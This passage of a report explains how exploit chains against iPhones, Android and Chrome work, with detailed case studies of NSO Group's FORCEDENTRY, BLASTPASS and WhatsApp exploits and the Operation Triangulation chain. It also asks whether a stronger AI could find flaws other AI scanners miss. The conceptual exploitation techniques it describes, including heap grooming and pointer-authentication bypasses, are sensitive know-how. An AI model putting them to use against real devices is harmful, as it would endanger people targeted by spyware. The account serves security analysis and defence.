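# Exploit chains against heavily defended phones and browsers, and what they suggest about a leading AI

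## How attacks on phones and browsers work, and what defends against them

An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers never intended. A single exploit rarely gets an attacker far on a current phone, because the makers have divided the system into compartments, and breaking into one does not give access to the others. Attackers therefore build an exploit chain, which runs several exploits in sequence, each providing the access the next one needs. They usually do this to install spyware, which can copy the owner's messages, listen through the microphone and track the phone's location.

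iPhones, Android phones and the Chrome browser are among the most heavily tested consumer products in the world. Their makers run automated tests on them day and night, pay outsiders for reports of flaws and employ researchers whose job is to break in first. Working chains keep turning up all the same. At the end of September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, the part of its operating systems that draws images and documents, which attackers were already using. Meta's product security team had found it, as Kovacs reported in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (2026), and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*, counted it as the second such flaw Apple had patched that year. A month earlier Apple had warned customers in 110 countries that someone might be targeting them with spyware,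 according to Citizen Lab's *'Unprecedented' Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). Citizen Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates such attacks. The warnings concern suspected attacks, so the number of phones actually infected may be much smaller.

### The basic terms

Suppose a phone previews every picture it receives. Each picture file starts with the picture's dimensions, and the program that reads the file sets aside that much memory before copying the picture in. If the program doesn't check that the contents fit, an attacker can send a file that lists small dimensions but contains a larger picture. The excess data overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include an address that determines which instructions the program runs next. This is called a buffer overflow. It is one form of memory corruption, the general name for flaws that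 let an attacker read or write memory the program wasn't meant to expose. Another common form is use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, which an attacker may have since filled with other data.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a 2025 post by the company's security engineers, identifies memory corruption flaws as the common element in known spyware chains against iPhones, Android and Windows, and describes these flaws as interchangeable. When a fix removes one, an attacker can often substitute another and keep the rest of the chain, which partly explains why years of fixes have not ended the attacks.

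If an attacker uses the picture flaw before a fix is publicly available, the flaw is a zero-day. Once the maker ships a fix, the flaw becomes an n-day, and it still works on every device whose owner has not updated. The attack is zero-click because the phone draws the preview by itself, without the victim doing anything. A one-click attack needs a tap, such as opening a link. The distinction is less clear on the web. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) described how Citizen Lab had traced spyware infections at the broadcaster to targeted advertisements. The article calls this zero-click delivery because the victims tapped on nothing malicious, though an advertisement can only reach someone who is browsing or using an app.

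Recent events suggest that N-days, flaws that already have a fix, are still a threat to phones that haven't been updated. In November 2026 the security firm Sekoia described attackers who had planted code on websites their targets were likely to visit. anoni.net's *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that the code picked an exploit to match each visitor's phone and browser version, and that every flaw it used already had a fix. By December a surge in infections, covered in Arghire's *Telegram, WhatsApp Urge Users to Immediately Update Older iPhones* (2026), had led WhatsApp to log out people with vulnerable iPhone software until they updated. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) attributed the infections to malicious websites and exploit kits, ready-made collections of exploits.

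A fix can temporarily help attackers. Chrome's source code is public, so anyone can study a fix and work out the flaw behind it before the update reaches users. Chrome's developers call this interval the patch gap. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) puts the time to assess, fix, test and release at one or two days, and reports that the wait for people to restart their browsers is a significant part of the remaining risk.

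### The stages of a chain

A chain starts in code that handles data from strangers. This may be a parser, which reads files such as the picture above, or the part of a browser that turns a web page into what appears on the screen. The first exploit corrupts memory there. The attacker can then read and change that one program's memory and, with more work, run instructions with the program's rights.

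The extra work comes from mitigations, defences that make a class of flaws harder to exploit without fixing each flaw. On iPhones the most important at this point is pointer authentication (PAC), a hardware check that stops an attacker from redirecting a program with forged addresses. *Operating system integrity*, part of Apple's security guide, explains that the processor uses secret keys to compute a short signature for an address and stores it in spare bits of the address itself. The processor checks the signature before the program uses the address, and the program aborts if it does not match. An attacker who has overwritten an address, as in the picture example, now has an address without a valid signature. The second stage of many iPhone chains is therefore a PAC bypass, a way to obtain valid signatures or avoid needing them. Apple has described one weakness in its first version of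 PAC, where small timing differences in the processor could reveal the correct signature. A bypass turns limited tampering with memory into freedom to run code, though it doesn't give the attacker access to any new data.

That code is still inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a compromised program can reach. The process that displays web pages cannot open the photo library directly. It has to send requests to more trusted processes, which can grant or refuse them. The third stage, the sandbox escape, exploits a flaw in one of those processes or in the underlying operating system, giving the attacker the wider rights of whatever has been compromised. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of 2025's zero-days by Google's threat intelligence group, reports that none of the browser sandbox escapes discovered that year attacked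 the browser's own general sandbox code. Each went through a component of the operating system or the hardware, such as the software that drives a graphics chip. Browser makers have strengthened their own code, and attackers have moved to the components around it, which other companies often write.

The attacker's next target is the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who controls it can usually read any app's data and disable many of the checks that block unapproved software. On iPhones with an A15 chip or later, a small component with higher privileges than the kernel protects the tables that determine which memory each process may use. Apple designed this protection to hold even when attackers can write to the kernel's memory. On these phones, an attacker may therefore gain only partial control of the kernel, and some chains need one more exploit to gain full control.

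Finally, the attacker installs the spyware. The earlier stages were needed to get it onto the phone with enough privileges to work. Encryption does not protect messages from spyware with this level of access, because the spyware reads them on the phone, where they are decrypted for the owner.

Exploit chains have grown longer as defences have improved. Several that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities. They also saw attackers use a single flaw and accept more limited results, such as access within one app. A long chain is fragile because fixing any one link can break it, but the attacker then needs to replace only that link.

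### Who builds the chains

State intelligence agencies and their contractors have long developed exploits for their own use. Commercial surveillance vendors sell governments spyware and the exploits that install it, so a government no longer needs its own specialists in finding flaws. In 2025, for the first time in its records, Google's threat intelligence group attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. The group describes one vendor, Intellexa, as a prolific procurer and user of zero-days, so at least some vendors buy them from others. The infections at Al Jazeera involved spyware from another vendor, Candiru. Vendors also disguise spyware as ordinary apps. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reported on spyware that passed as a support app for Italian users for six months.

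Until recently the victims were carefully chosen, and Apple wrote in 2025 that the only system-level attacks it saw on iPhones came from this kind of spyware and hit very few people. But by November 2026 criminals were using tools of the same grade against ordinary iPhone owners, and AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) cited a security report in which criminal attacks made up most of the detections.

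### Fuzzing and its blind spots

The makers' largest automated effort is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. A modern fuzzer starts from valid files, alters them at random and records which parts of the program each altered file reaches. It keeps the files that reach new code and alters those further. This works very well for the picture flaw because the fuzzer eventually produces a file whose contents exceed the stated size, and the program crashes.

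Google built its system, ClusterFuzz, for Chrome and was running it on more than 25,000 processor cores when it released the code (Google, 2019). By February 2023 ClusterFuzz had found about 27,000 bugs in Google's own software, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms. Since 2016 Google has also offered the service free to open-source projects as OSS-Fuzz, which runs on 100,000 virtual machines. By May 2025 OSS-Fuzz had helped identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page. Phones and browsers benefit directly because they contain so much open-source code. Chrome and its sister projects depend on more than 2,300 outside components, about 1,700 of which ship to users in some form.

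Fuzzing seldom raises false alarms, which is an advantage over most other methods. Each report comes with an input that makes the program fail, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts OSS-Fuzz's false positive rate near zero. Google now attaches AI-written fixes to some of these reports. Chrome's developers still find fuzzing especially good at exposing bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

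GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes vulnerabilities that fuzzing missed, found by auditing projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. The audit found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework used on Linux desktops, after seven years of fuzzing. The fuzzers had been reaching only about 19% of its code. The audit also found a critical flaw in a library that a standard Linux document viewer used to read an old scanning format. The library shipped by default, but nobody had included it in the tests.

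Better coverage would have helped in both cases, but a fuzzer can miss flaws even in code it runs. In the author's example, a simple piece of web-server code, a fuzzer runs one function 1,910 times and finds nothing because it never tries the single value that would crash it. Other flaws need an input of more than two gigabytes, or take seconds or even hours to appear, when a fuzzer typically allows each attempt a few thousandths of a second. The projects he audited are open-source Linux software, so their figures are weak evidence of how thoroughly Apple or Google test their own code, but the reasons the flaws survived apply to any program.

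A fuzzer can also detect a flaw only if it causes some visible failure. In early 2026 Google used an AI system to find a Chrome flaw that had survived for more than 13 years. The flaw let a compromised web-page process make the rest of the browser read local files. A browser need not crash when it wrongly hands over a file, which is probably part of why automated tests had missed the flaw for so long.

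### People who look for flaws

Bug bounties bring in outsiders with different habits and ideas, who can find flaws that no automated test would reach. Apple has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since it opened its programme to the public in 2020. Google paid a record total of over $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts Chrome's share at $3.7 million and that of Android and Google's devices at $2.9 million. Bounties don't uncover flaws whose finders prefer to keep them or sell them elsewhere. Outsiders also look where they expect to be paid, so fewer of them examine dull or obscure code.

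The companies also employ attackers of their own. Google's Project Zero looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Apple's Security Engineering and Architecture team studies how real spyware chains move from one stage to the next, and its offensive researchers spent 2020 to 2025 attacking a single new memory protection before customers received it. Such teams can recognise a technique behind many separate bugs and have the product redesigned to block it, which bounty hunters can seldom do. But the teams have few people and are responsible for an enormous amount of code, and the only real chains they can study are those that somebody has caught.

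In 2026, Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, after Google's developers used AI models to find and repair them. The fixes made it clearer how much earlier bug-hunting had missed, even though Chrome had been under continuous fuzzing for more than a decade. Not every one of those bugs was old or useful to an attacker.

### Defences that do not depend on finding the flaw

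Sandboxes are designed to contain the damage from flaws, on the assumption that some will always remain. Apple treats isolation as its core defence because it considers modern browser engines exceptionally complex. It has stopped the process that handles web pages from sending messages directly to thousands of points in the rest of the system. This makes an escape harder to find, but the process still has to communicate with something outside the sandbox, and the change does not stop an attacker who already has an escape.

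Safer languages remove the cause of memory errors. Most browser and operating-system code is in C or C++, which leave the programmer to keep track of memory. In a memory-safe language such as Apple's Swift or the open-source Rust, the picture program in the earlier example would stop with an error instead of letting the surplus spill over. Apple uses Swift for new code and selected rewrites. Chrome's developers are replacing components with a bad history, such as image decoders and font software. Bawa (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that they had also begun moving part of the code that enforces the browser's internal boundaries to Rust.

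The vast majority of Chrome is still written in C++, and replacing it will take years. Meanwhile, the developers are adding mitigations to the old code, such as MiraclePtr, which neutralises many use-after-free flaws. They expect diminishing returns from such measures within a few years. Apple's newest phones also check memory accesses in hardware. None of this prevents logic errors, where the program does what its author wrote but the author was wrong about what was safe.

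Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 as an optional setting for the few people likely to face spyware, such as journalists and dissidents. It restricts attachments, link previews and incoming calls (Fortune, 2022). A stranger's message can then no longer reach a flaw in the preview code, even if the flaw is still there.

Lockdown Mode has a good record. Citizen Lab noted that, as of August 2026, Apple had not seen a successful attack on a device with the mode switched on. An undetected attack would not appear in that record, however. On 3 November the research team Calif posted a video of an exploit running on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. By 8 November Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded, so it was still unclear how much of the protection the exploit defeats. The mode's greater limitation is that it makes a phone less convenient to use, and most phone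 owners will never turn it on.

Well-funded defenders have searched phone and browser software for vulnerabilities for years, and small expert teams have still found enough of them to build working exploit chains. AI systems are now taking over much of the searching, including broad defensive scanning, which means systematically searching widely used software for vulnerabilities so that they can be fixed. If many weaker AIs scan the same code, might a slightly stronger one still have a large capability margin, meaning a set of vulnerabilities it can find and exploits it can build that the others cannot?

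## NSO Group's iMessage and WhatsApp exploits

The evidence on NSO Group, the Israeli vendor of the Pegasus spyware, is unusually good. Researchers have recovered several of its iPhone exploits from victims' phones, and a lawsuit by WhatsApp forced NSO executives to testify about the company's exploits for that app. The evidence covers several years for both the iPhone and WhatsApp, and shows that NSO found a new way to attack each after its maker had blocked the old one.

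In 2016, Pegasus targets received text messages with a link, and the attack worked only if they tapped it. By 2018 NSO was supplying zero-click exploits for a wide range of phones, and a customer often needed only a phone number. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), a study of internal documents from the lawsuit, describes how a government operator enters the number and Pegasus checks whether it belongs to a smartphone, whether the phone runs iOS or Android, which network it is on and which apps it has. The results narrow down which exploit might work, and the operator then approves the attempt.

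NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that he had never seen Pegasus let customers pick a zero-click exploit, because they "don't care which vector they use" as long as they get their intelligence. His testimony appears in Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025), a transcript of deposition excerpts for the trial. Customers pay for access to phones, so when a fix disables an exploit, NSO has to find another or fail to provide that access.

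### FORCEDENTRY

In 2021 Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY, an iMessage exploit used against a Saudi activist, and shared a sample with Google's Project Zero. Project Zero's Beer and Groß analysed it with Apple's security engineers and judged it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen.

The attack began with a feature that makes GIFs, the short animated images people send in chats, loop endlessly instead of playing once. Well before displaying a message, iMessage made an edited copy of every incoming file whose name ended in .gif. Judging by the name of the function that did this, Apple's programmers probably meant it to copy the file and change one setting. Instead, it decoded the image and redrew it, using a library that identified the format from the file's contents and ignored its name. A stranger could therefore send a file named .gif that was really in any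 of more than 20 image formats, some of them obscure and complicated. This exposed probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code to attack.

The attackers sent a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a late-1990s format that office scanners once used to store black-and-white scans in very small files. Apple appears to have written most of its PDF decoder, but the JBIG2 part came from Xpdf, an open-source PDF reader, so anyone could study the code.

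JBIG2 saves space by storing repeated shapes only once. A page of English text has many copies of the letter e, so the encoder can keep one e and a list of the places where it belongs. Since no two scanned letters look exactly alike, the format can also store the difference between the shared shape and each original. The decoder then corrects the shape pixel by pixel with logical operations, each of which combines two black-or-white values into one.

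The flaw was an integer overflow, a classic programming error. Before the decoder draws a piece of text, it adds up how many shapes it will need and reserves memory for them. The counter has a maximum, and if a file lists enough shapes to exceed it, the count starts again from near zero. The decoder then reserves far too little memory and writes past the end of it.

On its own, the error would have made the decoder write more than 32 gigabytes of stray data and crash. The attackers arranged the phone's memory so that the first few stray writes changed the decoder's list of things to draw, which made the writing stop early. The next few changed the recorded size of the page, so the decoder treated the page as enormous and its ordinary drawing commands could read and alter memory far outside the image. Pointer authentication (PAC) did not catch the tampering because the stray data consisted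 of genuine objects of a closely related type, which passed the check.

The attackers still had to get past address space layout randomisation (ASLR), in which a phone loads programs at random addresses so that an attacker who can change memory won't know where anything is. In a browser, an attacker can get around ASLR with a script that inspects memory and calculates the right addresses. An image decoder offers no scripting language and goes through the drawing commands only once, in order.

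NSO's developers built a computer out of the drawing commands. The logical operations that correct pixels can act on single bits, and once the page had no effective limits, they could act on bits almost anywhere in the program's memory. Enough of these operations combined can perform any calculation, as a processor's circuits do. The file contained over 70,000 commands, which together formed a small processor with registers, a 64-bit adder and a circuit for comparing numbers. While the phone was decoding this one picture, the attackers used the processor to search memory, do arithmetic and start the next stage, the escape from the sandbox.

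### Why BlastDoor did not contain it

Apple had prepared for attacks like this by introducing BlastDoor, a tightly restricted process that unpacks incoming iMessages, with iOS 14 in 2020. BlastDoor was meant to leave an exploit hidden in a message with very little it could reach.

FORCEDENTRY avoided BlastDoor, the strong sandbox Apple had built for handling dangerous data in iMessage. Apple had left the function that copied GIFs outside BlastDoor, in a different process with a less restrictive sandbox, and iMessage passed the attacker's file directly to that function.

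Apple fixed the counting error in iOS 14.8 on 13 September 2021. A week later, iOS 15 moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor, and in October an update for phones still on iOS 14 reduced the number of formats the copying function would accept. These later changes probably did more good than the fix, which removed one flaw but left any others in those 20 formats exposed to the same trick. After the move, an attacker with a different image flaw would also have needed to escape BlastDoor's stricter sandbox.

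Nobody had found the flaw earlier, probably because few people realized an iMessage could reach this code. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation, since the code was public and the error was of a familiar type. An engineer listing what strangers can send to an iPhone would include GIFs and photographs, but would be unlikely to think of an office-scanner format inside a PDF with a false name. Fuzzing has a similar limitation, because a fuzzer that randomly alters valid GIFs will almost never produce a PDF containing a JBIG2 image, however long it runs.

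### BLASTPASS

Two years later NSO was getting into iPhones through another image format, and attackers have since used image files against Samsung phones too. On 7 September 2023 Apple released iOS 16.6.1 to stop a zero-click chain that Citizen Lab had found in use against an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. The chain, which Citizen Lab named BLASTPASS, had worked on iOS 16.6, the latest version at the time. The images arrived in a pass for Apple's Wallet app, which normally holds a ticket or a boarding card.

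The flaw was in the open-source library for WebP, an image format from 2010. Chrome uses the same library, so it was exposed too. According to Beer's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Apple reported the flaw to the WebP developers on 6 September, they published a first fix the next day, and Google released a corrected version of Chrome on 12 September. The five days between the published fix and the corrected Chrome are an example of the patch gap.

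WebP's lossless variant uses Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common values and longer codes to rare ones. The file stores only the lengths of the codes, and the decoder builds lookup tables from them. Five of these tables share one area of memory. WebP's developers had calculated in advance how large this area needed to be, and the calculation was correct for any valid set of tables. But the decoder built the tables before checking that they were valid, and invalid tables could need slightly more memory than that.

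Google had been fuzzing Chrome continuously for years without catching the flaw. Two weeks after Apple's update, Ben Hawkes, a former leader of Project Zero, and a collaborator published the first detailed explanation of its cause, which helps show how a fuzzer could miss it. Fuzzers favour files that reach new code, but every ordinary picture of this type already runs the code that builds the tables, so a fuzzer would not have favoured a file that came close to overflowing the memory. The overflow also needs a rare combination in which several tables take up nearly all the available space and another breaks the rules in a particular way. Random changes to the code lengths will mostly produce tables that the decoder rejects harmlessly. This explanation is an inference from the way the flaw works, but GitHub's audit described the same kind of blind spot.

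A better way to find the flaw would have been to read the library's code and check whether the calculated size also holds for invalid tables. Human reviewers naturally ask this kind of question, but it is hard to express as a fuzzing target.

#### What Project Zero added in 2025

The explanations of 2023 left it unclear how the exploit worked, because the flaw gives an attacker very little control. The decoder writes one small value, which the attacker can hardly vary, at a fixed distance past the end of the reserved memory. It then detects that the table is invalid and stops reading the file. In a zero-click attack, the sender also can't react to what happens on the phone. Working with Amnesty International's Security Lab, Beer obtained samples of the exploit and crash logs from failed attempts, and then worked out most of how it succeeded.

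The WebP file was 5.5 megabytes, but only about a kilobyte of it was picture data. Nearly all the rest was in a metadata field meant for camera manufacturers' notes. Reading this field made the phone request memory almost half a million times, which placed the attackers' data where they wanted it. The one stray value then landed in the phone's record of which memory was in use and made a small block appear much larger than it was. A second image in the same pass filled the enlarged block, overwriting data that belonged to something else. The attackers used a Wallet pass, even though iMessage accepts WebP pictures on their own, because the phone opens the images in a pass one after another, which let the attack continue after the first image had failed.

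The BLASTPASS file already contained the correct addresses for the phone that received it, so the exploit did not need a computer made of pixels. This means the attackers knew the phone's model, exact version of iOS and random offset before they built the file. Beer suspects they learned the offset from an earlier exchange of messages through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling home devices, but he had no sample of that stage. Splitting the attack in two made the part he could examine simpler than FORCEDENTRY.

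The attackers got past PAC without forging any signatures. An iPhone signs the addresses of functions, but a program often looks up a function in a table, and in this case the address of the table was not signed. The attackers could point the program at one genuine table after another, where the function addresses already had valid signatures, and so string together functions that Apple had written for other purposes.

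Beer's samples and tests indicated that the phone opened the images inside BlastDoor and that the attack code was written to run there, so the attackers had to escape it. Hawkes had supposed that the Wallet pass led the phone to process the image outside BlastDoor, much as the false GIF had in 2021. How the attackers escaped is still unknown, because they encrypted that stage and sent the key in a separate iMessage, which Beer and a colleague at the security firm iVerify could not recover. Apple knew about the image flaw and fixed it in the September update. If the escape depended on a second flaw that Apple hadn't found by other means, the update may have left that flaw in place for use in a later chain.

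In late 2024, Beer received crash logs, two of which strongly suggested that there was also a way to reach the WebP flaw outside BlastDoor. They came from phones that attackers had targeted in November 2023, two months after the fix, so somebody was still sending an exploit that no longer worked on an updated iPhone.

Beer also found that much of BLASTPASS was not new. Its oversized metadata and its method of getting past PAC both resembled those of PWNYOURHOME, an earlier NSO chain that Citizen Lab had described in April 2023 after examining phones infected in 2022. PWNYOURHOME had also started with HomeKit, and Apple responded with a small change that made iPhones reject certain HomeKit messages from implausible sources. Beer thinks BLASTPASS probably still used the same weakness or a closely related one. If he is right, NSO had to find a new image flaw but could keep much of the rest.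 That would have taken much less work than building a new chain, and it fits Apple's view that memory corruption flaws are interchangeable.

In both FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS, the attackers renamed a file to get it into a decoder that should not have accepted it. Beer concluded that separating processes makes exploit chains longer without necessarily reducing the code that a stranger's message can reach. He wanted Apple to map that code accurately and then reduce it.

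### Old exploits and updated phones in Serbia

On or around 16 August 2023, someone tried to infect the iPhones of two members of Serbian civil society through HomeKit, within about a minute of each other. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Targeting Against Serbian Civil Society* (2023) judged the method consistent with several Pegasus exploits but could not confirm which spyware the attackers had used. A news report from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *CSOs expose the targeting of Serbian pro-democracy activists with spyware*, said the attempts failed because both phones had the latest version of iOS. That explanation is slightly odd, since BLASTPASS still worked on the latest version of iOS three weeks later. Perhaps the attackers did not have access to NSO's newest exploit, or the attempts failed for some other reason.

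Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed a more recent attack that succeeded, in which a zero-click iMessage exploit installed Pegasus on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement. The signs of infection dated from December 2025 to January 2026. Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw as of iOS 18.4.1, so the attack is not proof that NSO had a new zero-day. Apple released that version in April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, more than seven months before the infection began.

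Citizen Lab doesn't state which version of iOS the student's phone was running, and neither does *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware*, by SHARE Foundation, the Serbian group that worked with it. If Citizen Lab is right about the fix, the phone must have had older software, and the attackers were using an n-day. According to CyberScoop's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab told reporters that Apple's updates had broken this exploit, and he urged everyone to install them.

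This was the first Pegasus infection that Citizen Lab had forensically confirmed in 2026. It is weak evidence that NSO could break into fully updated iPhones at the end of 2025, and no evidence that it couldn't. SHARE Foundation counted eleven other phones whose owners had received Apple's spyware warnings, and the exploits used against those phones are not publicly known. A vendor also has a good reason to use an old exploit whenever it will work, because each use of a new one may give a sample to someone like Beer. BLASTPASS showed that NSO could learn a phone's exact version of iOS before attacking, which would let it save its newer exploits for phones that require them.

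### Heaven, Eden and Erised

The evidence on WhatsApp comes mostly from sworn testimony and internal documents. It includes dates that examining a phone could not have revealed, but much less detail about the flaws.

NSO's developers reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and built a modified version of the app, which they called the WhatsApp Installation Server. According to WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025), NSO used it to create messages that hid malicious code and to send them through WhatsApp's own servers. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) reported in *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* that the attacks that led to the lawsuit exploited a vulnerability in audio calling.

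The court had ordered NSO to hand over Pegasus's source code, which would have shown much more. NSO produced only the code on one server, and let only Israeli citizens view it, in Israel. The *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) called this impracticable for a case in California and imposed sanctions.

NSO had three zero-click exploits for WhatsApp, which it grouped under the name Hummingbird, according to 9to5Mac. Their known dates are as follows.

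| Exploit | Known use | When WhatsApp disabled it |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Approved for use in January 2018 | 2018 |
| Eden | Attacks on about 1,400 users in April and May 2019 | 12 May 2019 |
| Erised | Late 2019 to at least May 2020 | Not publicly dated |

An internal NSO announcement of 25 January 2018 introduced Heaven as the company's first zero-click exploit for "broad Android devices". Shohat explained that "broad" meant a wide range of Android phones, not just Samsung models, and agreed that this coverage was significant for Pegasus. WhatsApp disabled Heaven before the end of 2018, according to a court filing described in CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued*.

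Eden replaced it. WhatsApp and Meta say they discovered the attack in May 2019 and closed the route on 12 May, so stopping it took them less than two weeks. By then NSO's customers had been using Eden for at least a month.

WhatsApp sued NSO on 29 October 2019. Tamir Gazneli, NSO's head of research and development, testified that Erised was in use from late 2019 up to May 2020, so NSO's customers were breaking into phones through WhatsApp while WhatsApp was suing over the previous exploit. In June 2020, NSO asked the court to dismiss the request for an injunction, arguing that WhatsApp was unlikely to suffer future injury because the attacks had stopped in May 2019.

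Erised may have remained in use after May 2020. The court had limited the evidence to the period between 29 April 2018 and 10 May 2020, and NSO told its witnesses not to answer questions about anything outside it. The filing that CyberScoop described states that Erised was in use until "at least" May 2020, and adds only that changes to WhatsApp eventually disabled it.

### Staff, money and targets

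Franceschi-Bicchierai reported in *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* (2025) that NSO and its parent company had between 350 and 380 employees, and that the research unit spent $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. Meta wrote in *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025) that NSO had admitted to spending tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to install its spyware through messaging apps, browsers and operating systems.

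In each of those two years, NSO's research unit spent more than Apple's public bounty programme has paid outside researchers since 2020, which is about $35 million. The sums aren't directly comparable, because NSO's research budget may cover spyware as well as exploits, and Apple's bounties exclude the salaries of its own security staff. But NSO needs only a few usable flaws, while Apple has to worry about all of them. When Apple fixes a flaw, NSO loses that exploit but still has the researchers who found it.

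NSO's customers paid enough to support this. NSO charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to use its WhatsApp exploits and took in at least $31 million in 2019, according to expert testimony cited in The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. That revenue equals about five licences at the top price. Reuters' *Meta suit against Israel's NSO offered rare insight into world of cyberespionage* gives a similar "standard price" of $7 million for European governments between 2018 and 2020.

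The number of targets is much less certain. The lawsuit concerned roughly 1,400 WhatsApp users. Slashdot's *Court Documents* cites testimony from NSO's head of research that the company had targeted "between hundreds and tens of thousands" of devices, a range too wide to be very informative. WhatsApp's lawyers emphasise the upper end in Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*. The Times of Israel's *Israel's NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million* reports Gazneli's testimony that NSO had broken into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020. A figure in the thousands seems safest, and it means that NSO's customers used these exploits far more often than the few recovered samples would suggest.

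Shohat also testified that he knew of no competitor in 2018 or 2019 that could attack such a broad range of Android phones without a click. By his deposition in August 2024, he believed that some could. This is weak evidence, because vendors hide their best work from one another and an executive has an interest in saying that his company was ahead. If he was right, NSO led other vendors in this kind of attack for between one and six years.

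Legal pressure has not obviously changed NSO's behaviour. In 2021 the United States severely restricted American companies' dealings with it, as Beer and Groß noted at the time, and more zero-click chains followed. In May 2025 the jury in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO awarded over $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge found the award excessive and told Meta to accept $4 million or face a new trial on the amount, according to Law360's *WhatsApp Inc. et al v. NSO Group Technologies Limited et al*. She also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed in November, Smalley (2025) reported in *USA*.

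### How quickly NSO replaced its exploits

Erised is the replacement with the clearest dates. WhatsApp closed Eden on 12 May 2019, and NSO had a successor in use before the end of the year, so it was without a zero-click route through WhatsApp for less than eight months. WhatsApp's lawyers maintain that NSO developed Erised after losing Eden. If so, NSO also took less than eight months to find a flaw and turn it into an exploit that customers could use. The gap between Heaven and Eden was under 15 months and may have been much shorter, since published accounts date the end of Heaven only to 2018 and NSO had Eden by April 2019.

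The dates for iMessage are rougher. Apple fixed FORCEDENTRY in September 2021, NSO's customers were using PWNYOURHOME at some point in 2022, and BLASTPASS was in use by September 2023. These dates depend on when researchers found an infected phone, and NSO may have been using each chain for months before that. It may also have had the next exploit ready before Apple fixed the last one, in which case it might have lost access for only a few days. Short gaps could mean either that NSO develops exploits quickly or that it develops them slowly and keeps several in reserve, and the dates don't show which.

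NSO had other ways to compromise phones, so it stayed in business after losing one. In its 2025 statement, six years after WhatsApp shut off Eden, Meta wrote that NSO had admitted Pegasus could still compromise iPhones or Android phones. As the Serbian infection shows, that could be true even without an exploit for the latest software.

NSO can see many of its failures. Amnesty International published a screen from the Pegasus console showing a failed zero-click attempt, with a note that there had been contact with the phone and that the operator could try again later. Outsiders can see a failed attack only if it leaves traces and somebody examines the phone, as happened with Beer's crash logs and the two Serbian activists in 2023. Flaws that NSO's researchers never managed to exploit leave no traces, and neither do periods when Pegasus had no way into a current iPhone.

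Fixes evidently caused NSO some trouble. Shohat testified that he preferred technology companies not to know about its exploits, because they might then fix the vulnerabilities. But the public evidence doesn't show whether replacing an exploit typically took a small team a few weeks or most of the research staff half a year. The evidence also comes from a vendor that kept finding new exploits. A company that lost its only exploit and gave up after failing to find another would have left no such series to study.

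## Coruna, a kit covering four years of iPhone software

Coruna, an exploit kit that Google disclosed in March 2026, contains 23 iPhone exploits in five complete chains. This is closer to a full inventory of what a well-funded developer has at once than NSO's exploits, which reached researchers one at a time. One of the exploits in Coruna is an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation, an attack that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on its own employees' phones.

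### Operation Triangulation

Kaspersky was monitoring its office Wi-Fi when it noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones. Attackers had targeted dozens of its employees, and its researchers needed more than six months to work out how. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) called the exploit chain the most sophisticated they had seen. It used four zero-days and was designed for iOS versions up to 16.2.

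The zero-click attack used an iMessage attachment to exploit a flaw in an undocumented TrueType font instruction that dated from the early 1990s and that only Apple's software supported. Ordinary fonts had no reason to use the instruction, so a fuzzer that started from them would probably never have tried it, which may be why the flaw lasted for three decades.

The second flaw was an integer overflow in the kernel, the same kind of error as the miscounted shapes in FORCEDENTRY. It let the attackers read and write all of the phone's memory. They also had a PAC bypass for recent models. The Page Protection Layer (PPL), a hardware-based defence, still guarded the most sensitive parts of kernel memory.

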